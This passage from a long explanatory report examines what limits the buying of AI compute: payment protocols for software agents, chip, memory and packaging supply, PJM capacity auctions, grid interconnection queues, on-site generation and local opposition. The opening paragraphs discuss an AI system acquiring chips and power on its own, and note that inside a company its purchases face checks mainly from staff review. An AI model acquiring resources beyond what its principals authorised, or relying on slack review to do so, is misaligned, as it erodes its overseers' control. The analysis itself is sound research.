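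Payment companies have been making it easier for software to spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has a user sign a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy, which gives the seller evidence of the user's consent. Coinbase's x402, from the same year, lets a program pay a website directly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. This suits small purchases such as a few GPU-hours. It helps much less with a five-year lease, where the seller needs assurance about future payments.

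A human partner can supply a legal name, a bank account and a signature, and takes on liability for what the agent buys. A newly formed company can do the same, but it has no financial records or credit history, so large sellers would ask it for prepayment or a guarantor. More people also examine the buyer when an order is bigger, including lenders, utility staff and lawyers. An AI system working inside an established company faces fewer of these checks because the company already has financial records, credit and the authority to sign. Whether its purchases go through then depends mainly on how closely the company's own staff review them.

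## How chip and electricity supply respond to higher prices

A buyer with good credit and a legal identity can outbid others for chips and power that already exist. Its money increases the total supply only to the extent that chipmakers and power companies produce more when prices rise.

### Measuring the response

The formula for supply elasticity is:

E = (% change in quantity supplied) ÷ (% change in price)

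In an invented example, the price of a memory chip rises by 50 percent and stays there. Factories are already running at full capacity, so in the first few months they produce only 1 percent more, and E = 1/50 = 0.02. After two years, new equipment in existing buildings has raised output by 20 percent, and E = 0.4. After five years, new factories have doubled output, and E = 2. For very large changes, economists often use ln(Q₂/Q₁) ÷ ln(P₂/P₁) instead, which gives the same answer whichever point they start from.

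When the elasticity is only 0.02, extra demand mostly raises the price. If customers insisted on 10 percent more chips and nobody cut back, the price would have to rise by 500 percent. In practice some customers do cut back, so a single buyer faces a more responsive supply than the whole market does:

E(buyer) = (E + (1 − s) × D) ÷ s

Here *s* is the buyer's share of the market, and *D* is the percentage by which other customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. With E = 0.02 and D = 0.3, a buyer with 1 percent of the market faces an elasticity of about 32, and can get 10 percent more chips by pushing the price up 0.3 percent. A buyer with half the market faces an elasticity of 0.34, and would have to push the price up 29 percent to get the same increase. In both cases, most of the extra chips are ones that other customers would otherwise have bought.

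Elasticities for AI chips are hard to estimate because the chips change every year. Crude oil is easier to study, and its producers also need time to add capacity. *Oil Price Elasticities and Oil Price Fluctuations* (Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello, 2019) estimates oil's short-run supply elasticity at about 0.1.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new chip factory (a fab) takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to SemiWiki. He was answering questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned fab, and added that there were no shortcuts. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a completely new manufacturing process, build the capacity and ramp it up.

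TSMC can make more advanced logic wafers without waiting for a new fab. It is converting 5-nanometer equipment to the newer 3-nanometer process, moving work between processes and getting more wafers out of each line. AI companies can also outbid other customers, who still buy most of the advanced logic wafers.

TSMC is also building at a pace it calls unprecedented. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level, but it has made an exception for the 3-nanometer process because demand is so strong. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call, gives the dates for the 3-nanometer fabs in the table. The memory dates come from the South Korean company SK hynix, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

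| Expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| 3-nanometer fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| 3-nanometer fab in Japan | 2028 |
| SK hynix HBM plant in Indiana | Third quarter of 2029 |
| Doubling of SK hynix's total wafer capacity | By about mid-2031 |

TSMC now expects the Arizona fab to open slightly earlier than planned, so strong demand can bring an opening date forward a little. But a buyer that needs more wafers in early 2027 has to get them from fabs that are already running.

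Packaging is cheaper to expand than advanced wafer production. TSMC set out to double its capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins logic and memory, in both 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 it planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its $60–64 billion investment budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It planned to spend at least $42 billion on advanced wafer processes. On the October call, its chief financial officer said TSMC would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). He gave no figure, and an analyst on the call still listed packaging among the possible constraints, along with memory, electricity and the lasers used in data center networks.

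Memory looks like the slowest of the three to expand. Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK hynix's parent group, promised in June 2026 to double the chipmaker's wafer capacity within five years, or about 15 percent a year. Reports of the same remarks differ on how long a new factory takes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026) quotes him as saying at least three years, while Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity over five years* (2026) gives more than five years for a factory on a new site. The longer figure probably includes preparing the land.

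In March, Chey predicted that supply would fall more than 20 percent short of demand through 2030, Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026) reports. If demand grew by 15 percent a year, doubling capacity over five years would leave the percentage shortfall about the same. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the shortage to be worst in 2027, according to Yang and Li's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*. By August he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

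Memory makers benefit when customers expect scarcity, because worried customers accept higher prices and longer contracts. But profits also suggest that memory is scarce. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that Samsung, another of the three HBM makers, forecast an operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 more than 780 percent higher than a year earlier. Samsung couldn't have expanded its factories nearly that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

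High prices alone may not persuade a chipmaker to build, because a fab takes many years to earn back its cost. Memory makers remember 2023, when prices collapsed and SK hynix made a large loss. A buyer that commits to several years of purchases therefore gives a chipmaker a better reason to expand than one that only offers a high price today. TSMC sends its own staff to check whether American data centers are being built and have electricity. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from just over 40 percent to 44 percent but left its investment budget unchanged. In July it had said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it had begun to mention tight supplies of chipmaking equipment.

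### Spending and output

Despite these limits, the AI industry spends far more and gets far more computing power each year. Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 106 percent from a year earlier. After first-quarter earnings, the Financial Times put planned 2026 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025.

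These figures don't show how much capacity grew, because spending also rises when buyers pay more for the same thing. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's total AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If Nvidia's deliveries grew that fast while its revenue grew 2.06-fold, the price per unit of computing power fell to 62 percent (2.06/3.3) of its level a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because Epoch's estimate includes other companies' chips and Nvidia also sells networking equipment, but it suggests that Nvidia's revenue grew because it delivered more computing power, not because it charged more for the same amount.

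Better chip designs account for part of that growth. If each new chip did twice as much work as last year's, a 3.3-fold increase in computing power would take only 1.65 times as many chips.

These figures don't give an elasticity of supply. Quantity rose while the price per unit fell, so the formula would give a negative number. Better designs and factories planned years earlier increased what suppliers could sell at any price. The growth is strong evidence that sustained investment produces more compute, but it is only weak evidence that an extra billion dollars this year would produce more chips this year. The 77 percent increase in investment is even less informative about current output, because it includes land and buildings for sites that will open later, and some of it pays for more expensive memory.

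### PJM's capacity auctions

Electricity is easier to measure because a megawatt stays the same from year to year. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available during a future 12-month period, on top of what they earn from selling energy. Customers can also earn money in these auctions by agreeing to cut their use when power is short.

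PJM pays for accredited megawatts, which are a plant's maximum output reduced to reflect how reliably it can run when the grid is under most strain. The table's third column gives capacity before this reduction, because PJM changed its accreditation method in 2025/26 and accredited totals from before and after the change are hard to compare. The table's figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

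| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Installed capacity, including imports and promised cuts in use | Accredited shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 202,377 MW | None |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 195,853 MW | None |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 196,650 MW | None |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 200,994 MW | About 6,500 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 202,288 MW | 6,831 MW |

The price rose more than elevenfold, but installed capacity ended slightly lower than it began. Capacity grew 3.3 percent from its low point in 2025/26. Comparing that growth with the whole price increase gives an elasticity of ln(1.033) ÷ ln(11.24), or about 0.01. The true response may be somewhat larger, because higher prices may have kept open some old plants that would otherwise have closed.

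Supply showed early signs of responding to higher prices. PJM (2025) announced the 2026/27 auction result with the words "Supply Responds to Price Signal" and counted nearly 2,700 MW of new plants and upgrades, but its forecast of peak demand rose by more than 5,400 MW. New supply then fell to 774 MW in the next auction and 525 MW in the latest, held in July 2026 (Utility Dive). Before allowing for accreditation, 525 MW would run about 400,000 H100s. The total that PJM bought in July rose by 3,733 MW, but mainly because PJM rated plants as more reliable and fewer owners kept theirs out of the auction.

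AI companies could afford a much higher price. At $325 per MW-day, capacity costs about $119,000 per megawatt a year, or 1.4 percent of the $8.5 million that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a megawatt of computing equipment. The price went no higher because PJM and the region's governors had agreed on a cap to protect customers. The limits cover four auctions, and July's was the third (PJM 2026).

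PJM calculated that without the cap in July, the price in most of the region would have risen 71 percent to $554.72, and PJM would have bought just 77 MW more. That is an elasticity of less than 0.001. Because the auction pays every plant the same price, the total bill would have risen by $13.3 billion, or $173 million for each additional megawatt. Sellers had offered no other year-round capacity at any price. The cap kept out more capacity in the previous auction, when about 810 MW went unsold because the owners wanted more than $333.44, according to PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Report*, but this was only an eighth of the shortfall.

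These results support the view that bottlenecks limit supply at any price, but only over a couple of years. PJM held the July auction about 23 months before delivery, instead of the usual three years or more, so no one could have built a gas plant in response in time. The calculation also kept existing offers fixed, and PJM acknowledges that it doesn't know what sellers would have offered if there had never been a cap, since some might have started new plants years earlier.

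A high price for one year is also a weak incentive to build something that lasts for decades. PJM has therefore proposed a separate "backstop" purchase, with commitments of up to 15 years for plants that open by the 2032/33 delivery year. The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) describes the terms, which include an average price of up to $555 per MW-day. Over 15 years, that comes to about $3 million per accredited megawatt. Only the selected plants would receive it, so buying the full 6,831 MW would cost at most $1.4 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what removing the cap would have added to July's bill.

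The federal regulator approved most of this design in September 2026 but suspended the purchase until the end of February because of unresolved questions, including how to divide the cost. PJM filed an amended version a month later and now hopes to begin on March 1, 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Even with funding, new plants must pass a two-year connection study, which PJM has asked to cut to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

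Much of the shortage may also disappear before anyone builds a plant. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who think the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. AEP Ohio's expected demand from data centers also shrank. If the analysts are right, PJM's price signaled a shortage that existed largely in forecasts, and some of the unbuilt plants were not needed.

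### Using less instead

High prices can also end a shortage by reducing demand. In *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (2020), Deryugina, MacKay and Reif studied households in more than 250 Illinois communities whose electricity prices had changed. When the price rose by 1 percent, households used about 0.09 percent less in the first six months and 0.27 percent less after two years. Data centers probably respond less than households, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip.

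PJM's auctions show little sign of customers becoming more flexible. Customers offered to cut their electricity use by 9,321 MW for 2024/25 but by only 7,714 MW for 2028/29, although the price of capacity had risen elevenfold. Changes in PJM's rules may explain part of the decline.

Computing offers more room for savings because researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

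If the computation needed to train a given model kept halving every eight months, waiting would be a good substitute for building. The example training run in the discussion of GPU rentals needed about 145,000 H100s and 190 MW for 100 days. A developer who waited four years for a grid connection would then need only 1/64 as much computation, or about 2,300 GPUs and 3 MW. If the requirement halved only every 14 months, the run would need about 13,500 GPUs and 18 MW, which is still far easier to find.

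Smaller buyers may save less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the historical gain from better algorithms came from changes that help more as computation increases, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that small models had progressed much more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

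Efficiency can also increase total demand. If a new method halves the computation per task and customers respond by running three times as many tasks, they need 50 percent more computation than before. Wei argued in October that cheaper, more efficient AI models would increase demand for advanced chips. He has an interest in saying so, but in 2026 rents rose even for the H100, a chip first sold in 2022, while AI methods continued to improve.

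The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability is falling, but how much this helps depends on what the buyer wants. Someone who wants to run a model as capable as today's can wait, and will need fewer chips and less power each year. A company competing to train the best model benefits much less, because its rivals can use the same methods and put the saved computation into a larger training run.

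## Connecting a data center to power

A company racing to train the best model has to bring a hundred megawatts or more to one site, usually by applying for a grid connection, because it can't wait for better algorithms to reduce its need for electricity. The US has two kinds of interconnection queue, which people often confuse. Power plants wait in one for permission to sell electricity, and large loads such as data centers wait in the other for permission to use it.

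### From application to energizing

| Step | New power plant | New data center |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer pays a deposit, shows that it controls a site and joins a group of projects | The developer tells the local utility how much power it wants, where and by when |
| Study | Engineers model whether the lines can carry the plant's output away | Engineers model whether lines and substations can carry the site's peak load |
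| Upgrades | The grid owner prices and builds the missing equipment | The same, and the region may also need more power plants |
| Agreement | The developer signs an interconnection agreement or withdraws | The developer signs contracts for the construction costs and the service |
| Energizing | The plant passes tests and starts selling | The site passes tests and raises its load in stages |

Song and colleagues explain that grid operators generally judge whether a site has room by subtracting the capacity they have already promised from the capacity of the lines and substations. Suppose a substation can carry 300 MW and existing customers have rights to 200 MW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 131 MW, so it doesn't fit in the remaining 100 MW, even if the other customers use their full 200 MW on only a few afternoons a year. The developer then has to wait for a larger transformer or a new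 line.

The studies themselves are cheap. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central US, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a deposit of $100,000 to $300,000 for its main study of a large load. These terms appear in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission. SPP also limits how fast a large load may change, to 20 MW a minute. The servers in the example cluster draw about 91 MW during training and can drop most of that at once if the job stops, so the owner needs batteries or software to spread the change over nearly five minutes.

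In its annual count, Berkeley Lab found 2,061 GW of capacity (1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage) waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Most of it will probably never operate. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. More than 40 percent dropped out after signing an interconnection agreement. The median wait in 2025 was well over three years for an agreement and more than five years to start operating.

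These times have begun to fall. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025. Most of these plants must have applied around 2021, so their times are weak evidence about the rules that grid operators have introduced since. Developers now abandon weak projects after a median of 21 months instead of 35, which is a better sign because it frees engineers to study the others.

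Gas capacity in the queue grew from 247 to 305 GW in the same six months. Developers can evidently file new applications very quickly in response to high electricity prices. But at the end of 2025, only 18 percent of the gas capacity in the queue had even a draft agreement.

Money can't always get a developer back into a grid study cycle it has missed. Oklo, a nuclear reactor company, asked FERC to restore its 750 MW Virginia project to PJM's current interconnection study cycle, and FERC refused. Oklo estimated that missing the cycle would delay it by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*).

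### The Texas load queue

No single body counts data centers waiting for power across the country, but ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes how much power large customers have requested. The total rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By mid-2026 it had passed 438 GW, nearly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). That is five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

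Much of this demand is speculative. A developer can apply at several sites and build at whichever connects first, or try to sell a site once its connection is approved. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tally of ERCOT's slides, counts 9.0 GW with approval to energize in March 2026 and only 3.9 GW in operation.

The share of the queue now operating, 0.9 percent, understates the odds of success because most applicants joined within the past 18 months and couldn't have finished yet. lli-radar's growth figures imply a queue of about 38 GW in 2022. The 3.9 GW now operating is about 10 percent of that, not far from the 13 percent of power plants that succeed. This comparison is also rough, since some of the operating sites may have applied after 2022.

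Speculative requests delay real ones. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT used to study each project separately, using a process built for 40 to 50 projects, and then received 225 new requests. When one project changed or withdrew, engineers might have to restudy nearby projects. ERCOT now plans to study projects in batches and to admit only those with completed technical studies and committed money. Enverus, a data company, estimates that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would qualify for the first batch and that 62 more totaling 37 GW would have to wait for a later one (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). The governor halted the first batch in August.

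These rules can help a serious buyer, because money and preparation now matter more than applying early. But even if Enverus is right, the first batch would cover only 5 percent of the power customers have requested.

### How waits differ by region

Song and colleagues compare how long new data centers take from planning to connection in the main markets.

| Market | Years from planning to connection | Construction cost per MW |
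|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 | $11–12 million |
| Tokyo | 10 | $14–18 million |
| Frankfurt | 7 | $11–13 million |
| London | 7 | $12–14 million |
| Virginia | 7 | $11–12 million |
| Atlanta | 5 | $10–11 million |
| Singapore | 4 | $12–15 million |
| Sydney | 3 | $11–12 million |
| Dallas | 2.5 | $10–11 million |
| Mumbai | 2 | $6–7 million |

Amsterdam, Virginia and Sydney have the same construction costs, but their waits for power range from three to ten years. A developer who can build anywhere can save years by choosing a different city, often at no extra cost. This option suits large training runs, which don't need to be near users. The Dallas figure may already be too low, because Texas probably can't absorb its new requests without longer waits.

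Some grid operators have stopped taking applications. Song and colleagues list pauses in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, and earlier ones in Ireland and the UK that have since ended. Since January 2026, the Dutch rules have put housing, hospitals, schools and defense ahead of other customers, so a data center can't move up the queue by paying more. Ireland now requires data centers above roughly 10 MW to provide their own generation, on the site or nearby. The UK operator gives priority to the projects closest to being ready, so a company with money can at least prepare faster.

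### Faster studies

FERC concluded in June 2026 that the rules of six regional grid operators appeared inadequate for large loads. It ordered each operator to defend its rules or propose better ones, and suggested treating any new site of 50 MW or more as a large load. PJM, the largest of the six, expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers.

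FERC approved PJM's fast-track review for power plants. It covers up to 10 requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*).

PJM wanted to let data centers connect without new power plants to match their demand if they agreed to cut their use as an emergency approached. On October 9, FERC approved a registry of large loads but rejected this plan. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' authority over retail customers and appeared to discriminate against large loads. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner, who thinks data centers without critical functions should lose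 power before ordinary customers but wants state regulators to write that rule.

PJM tried again on November 16 with a proposed "Fast Energization Process", under which it would study power plants and large loads together and cut the study time from two years to 12 months. PJM now completes three full studies of each group of projects, but under the proposal it would run two rounds of screening and then one full study, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. It expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive around the end of 2028.

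The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, fears that combining the studies could complicate the process and lengthen delays, The Business Times reports. Even if PJM meets its target, the reform shortens only the study, so a developer facing a seven-year wait in Virginia would still wait six years unless the grid owner also built lines and substations faster.

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the six operators' responses, finds large differences between regions. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. SPP would connect some customers without grid upgrades but cut them off whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. A thousand H100s use about one megawatt-hour every hour and rent for more than $2,000 an hour, so few AI companies would want to stop running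 them when power reaches $25.

### Agreeing to use less at peak times

Muthiah and Parmar (2026), two consultants at ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that developers in crowded markets increasingly have to bring their own power or flexibility. Flexibility is far cheaper if the grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year. Song and colleagues cite an analysis in which the US grid could take 76 GW of new load, a tenth of its peak demand, if that load could cut its yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of about 22 hours at full load. At the rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, 100,000 H100s would lose about $5 million if they sat idle for 22 hours, and $2.1 billion if they waited a year for a guaranteed connection.

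Grid operators have begun to sell connections on these terms. SPP offers one for up to seven years while the customer waits for guaranteed service. PJM's November filing includes similar services. Customers would have to show they could cut their load within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend them for 120 days after one failure and end the service after a second.

A training job can save its progress and stop within a few minutes, and an operator with several sites can move some requests elsewhere. Batteries or backup generators can also carry the load for a few hours. The US government estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. But diesel generators pollute heavily, and their permits often limit how long they can run.

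Newkirk and colleagues' results support accepting some interruptions. They find that raising a site's uptime from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but that going above 99.9 percent isn't worth the cost anywhere in the US if the only benefit is more computing. Companies that serve customers around the clock may value reliability more.

### Bringing a power plant

A developer who doesn't want to depend on the grid can generate power at the site. If the plant never exports electricity, it can stay out of both queues, but the developer has to wait for manufacturers to supply the generating equipment.

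Lead times for gas turbines run from four to seven years. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers, had orders and reservations for around 80 GW and planned to produce about 20 GW a year, which implies a similar wait of about four years.

Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner, especially if the developer rents them, but their power costs more. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that electricity from a 10 to 20 MW plant in eastern Colorado would cost 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 draws about one kilowatt including cooling, so this would add roughly 20 cents to the hourly cost of a chip that rents for $2.40. Most AI companies could afford that, but they may not find enough turbines to rent because the supply is limited.

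Long waits for transformers delay both grid connections and most on-site plants. Song and colleagues report that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to high-voltage lines. A developer can save time by ordering transformers before the studies are finished, but risks buying the wrong ones.

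Solar panels and batteries come in small identical units from many factories, and crews can install them in parallel. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar microgrid, a private power system with no grid connection, takes 24 months. The microgrid has to be much larger than average demand would require, because it must power the data center through the cloudiest days of the year. They compare two sites with nearly the same annual sunshine. Power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in western Colorado and 61 cents in foggy northern California, because the worst five-day stretch in California is much darker.

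### Colossus and Microsoft's idle chips

xAI's first Colossus cluster is the best-known case of a company that refused to wait. When it moved into the former factory in Memphis in 2024, the site had only about 8 MW of grid power, a small fraction of what 100,000 H100s need. xAI brought in gas generators on trailers and had the cluster running within 122 days. It also installed Tesla batteries to absorb the sudden swings in the chips' demand.

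The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the region, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, when the cluster was already running. A new substation opened the following spring. Even the grid connection took only about a year.

The generators were more contentious because xAI ran its turbines without air-pollution permits. It relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which local officials accepted and environmental groups disputed. By spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, with a capacity of more than 400 MW. In July 2025, about a year after the first generators arrived, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of them. Part of xAI's speed came from operating before regulators had settled whether it needed permission. A company that waited for the permit would have lost much of that year or needed a site with more grid power.

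Other companies have had chips but not enough power to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory he couldn't plug in. He blamed a shortage of "warm shells", or buildings with power ready for use. Idle chips support the bottleneck view, but Nadella gave no number, and a shortage of warm shells can reflect slow construction as well as slow grid connections. Microsoft was also getting around the shortage by renting from companies that already had sites, including IREN.

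### What a year's wait costs

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on such delays. They start from the usual cost of electricity over a plant's life and add the value of the computing that a data center loses while it waits:

C = Σ[(K + O + V) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ[E ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

For each year *t*, *K* is the cost of building the power system, *O* the cost of running it, *V* the value of idle compute and *E* the energy delivered. The discount rate *r*, which is 7 percent in the main case, gives later amounts less weight. *V* is the number of idle GPU-hours times the hourly rent, so the $2.1 billion for 100,000 GPUs idle for a year is 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40.

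A comparison of solar, gas and the grid at more than 4,300 US locations puts the time to get power at two years for solar, four for gas, and two and a half to five for the grid, depending on the state. On energy cost alone, the grid is nearly always cheapest. When the cost of idle compute is included, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in 15 percent. If a gas plant takes only three years, solar is cheapest in 55 percent, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

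At one site in West Texas, solar power costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. As a simplified example, suppose the grid charges 6 cents and a data center there uses 900 million kilowatt-hours a year. Solar then costs $189 million a year more, or about $2.2 billion in today's money over 25 years at a 7 percent discount rate. The extra cost is worth paying if solar gets the chips running at least 13 months earlier.

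The winning solar design distributes direct current, the form of electricity that panels produce and chips use. This avoids converting to alternating current and back, which lowers the cost by 18 percent on average. But the design relies on some protection equipment that isn't yet on the market, and nobody has shown how such a system performs above 100 MW. A cautious developer could use ordinary alternating current instead. In West Texas that would cost $570 million more over the life of the project, about as much as leaving the chips idle for three months.

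### Whether the chips would really sit idle

The $2.1 billion loss applies to a buyer who already owns the chips and can't use them anywhere else. A buyer who orders them later still loses a year of revenue but also saves a year of costs. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, the saving on the cluster's 106 MW of servers is about $0.9 billion, which reduces the net loss to $1.2 billion, or $1.37 per GPU-hour.

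This difference can change whether a company should choose solar or the grid. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that, at the median US location, a company would be indifferent between the two if a GPU-hour were worth $1.61. Solar is clearly better in most places at $2.40, but the grid would be better in more than half of them at $1.37. The choice also depends on rental prices, which for one-year H100 contracts were about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, barely above the median, before rising again in 2026.

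A buyer whose chips have already arrived may also be able to put them in a rented building that has power, or sell them to someone who has such a building. The buyer then loses only the difference between what the chips earn there and what they would have earned at the planned site. During the shortage of early 2026, any cloud company with spare powered space would have wanted to fill it. If nobody has such space, as Nadella's remark suggests, the buyer bears the full loss.

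A value of $2.40 per GPU-hour may be too low for the richest AI companies. Newkirk and colleagues think training a leading model is probably worth substantially more, and Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to about $7.70. Such companies have good reason to choose the fastest power source at almost any price, while a smaller firm that rents out ordinary computing might do better to wait for the grid.

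The case for solar also depends on developers finishing in two years. Newkirk and colleagues took that figure from an earlier study and from industry experts, whereas their grid connection times come from the records of real power plants. They also assume developers can get land without delay. Panels need about four acres per megawatt, so a 600 MW solar field would cover around 2,500 acres, nearly four square miles. The land is cheap compared with the chips, but the developer may need a county's permission to build, and a two-year dispute would cancel solar's advantage over a four-year grid connection.

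## Local opposition, permits and moratoria

Developers need permission from several public bodies to build a data center or the solar field that would power it, and none of these bodies is allowed to sell that permission. A county that can refuse the solar field can also refuse the data center. The table lists the main bodies in the US, though the details vary by state.

| Body | What it decides |
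|---|---|
| Planning commission or zoning board | Whether the project fits the rules for that land, and whether to allow exceptions |
| County commission or city council | Rezoning, local tax breaks and sometimes water service |
| Utility commission | Rates and terms of electricity service, and in many states large power contracts |
| Air regulator | Permits for gas turbines and backup generators |
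| Water regulator or supplier | How much water the site may take and what it may discharge |
| Legislature | Statewide moratoria, tax rules and the powers of the other bodies |
| Governor | Orders to state agencies, and whether to sign or veto bills |
| Courts | Whether the other bodies followed the law |

A developer usually needs several of these approvals. If five bodies decided independently and each had a 90 percent chance of approving the project, the developer would get all five approvals only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

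### Opponents' reasons and developers' replies

Seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near their homes, according to a poll cited by Fortune (2026). Many worry about their electricity bills. Fortune also cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Developers reply that they can cover their own costs. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to buy 7 GW of power from Entergy Louisiana, which claims that Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from the sale, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

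Water is another common complaint. Tom's Hardware describes a site that used 29 million gallons in 15 months before neighbors noticed low water pressure. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, roughly what 200 American homes use. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as producing one almond, and Microsoft says its new design uses as little water as a restaurant. Microsoft's comparison is more relevant to neighbors, who need to know how much one site takes from the local supply.

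Residents also object to noise and to exhaust from gas plants built beside data centers. One such plant, a 35-turbine project for Amazon, has a permit to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Developers often build these plants because the grid is slow to connect their data centers, so blocking a grid connection can make air pollution worse.

Promises of jobs are also in dispute. Oracle representatives have said the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 people to run it.

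### Counting the projects

Data Center Watch publishes some of the most widely quoted figures on opposition. It belongs to 10a Labs, which PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* describes as an AI intelligence firm. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition "blocked or delayed", so some of them may still go ahead. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only cancellations. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) reports that Heatmap counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. More than 20 followed in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

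According to the newest count, from Relae, community pushback ended 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Industrial Info, which sells a database of industrial projects, has a much larger total, but it covers planned construction starts over three years.

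| Counter and period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
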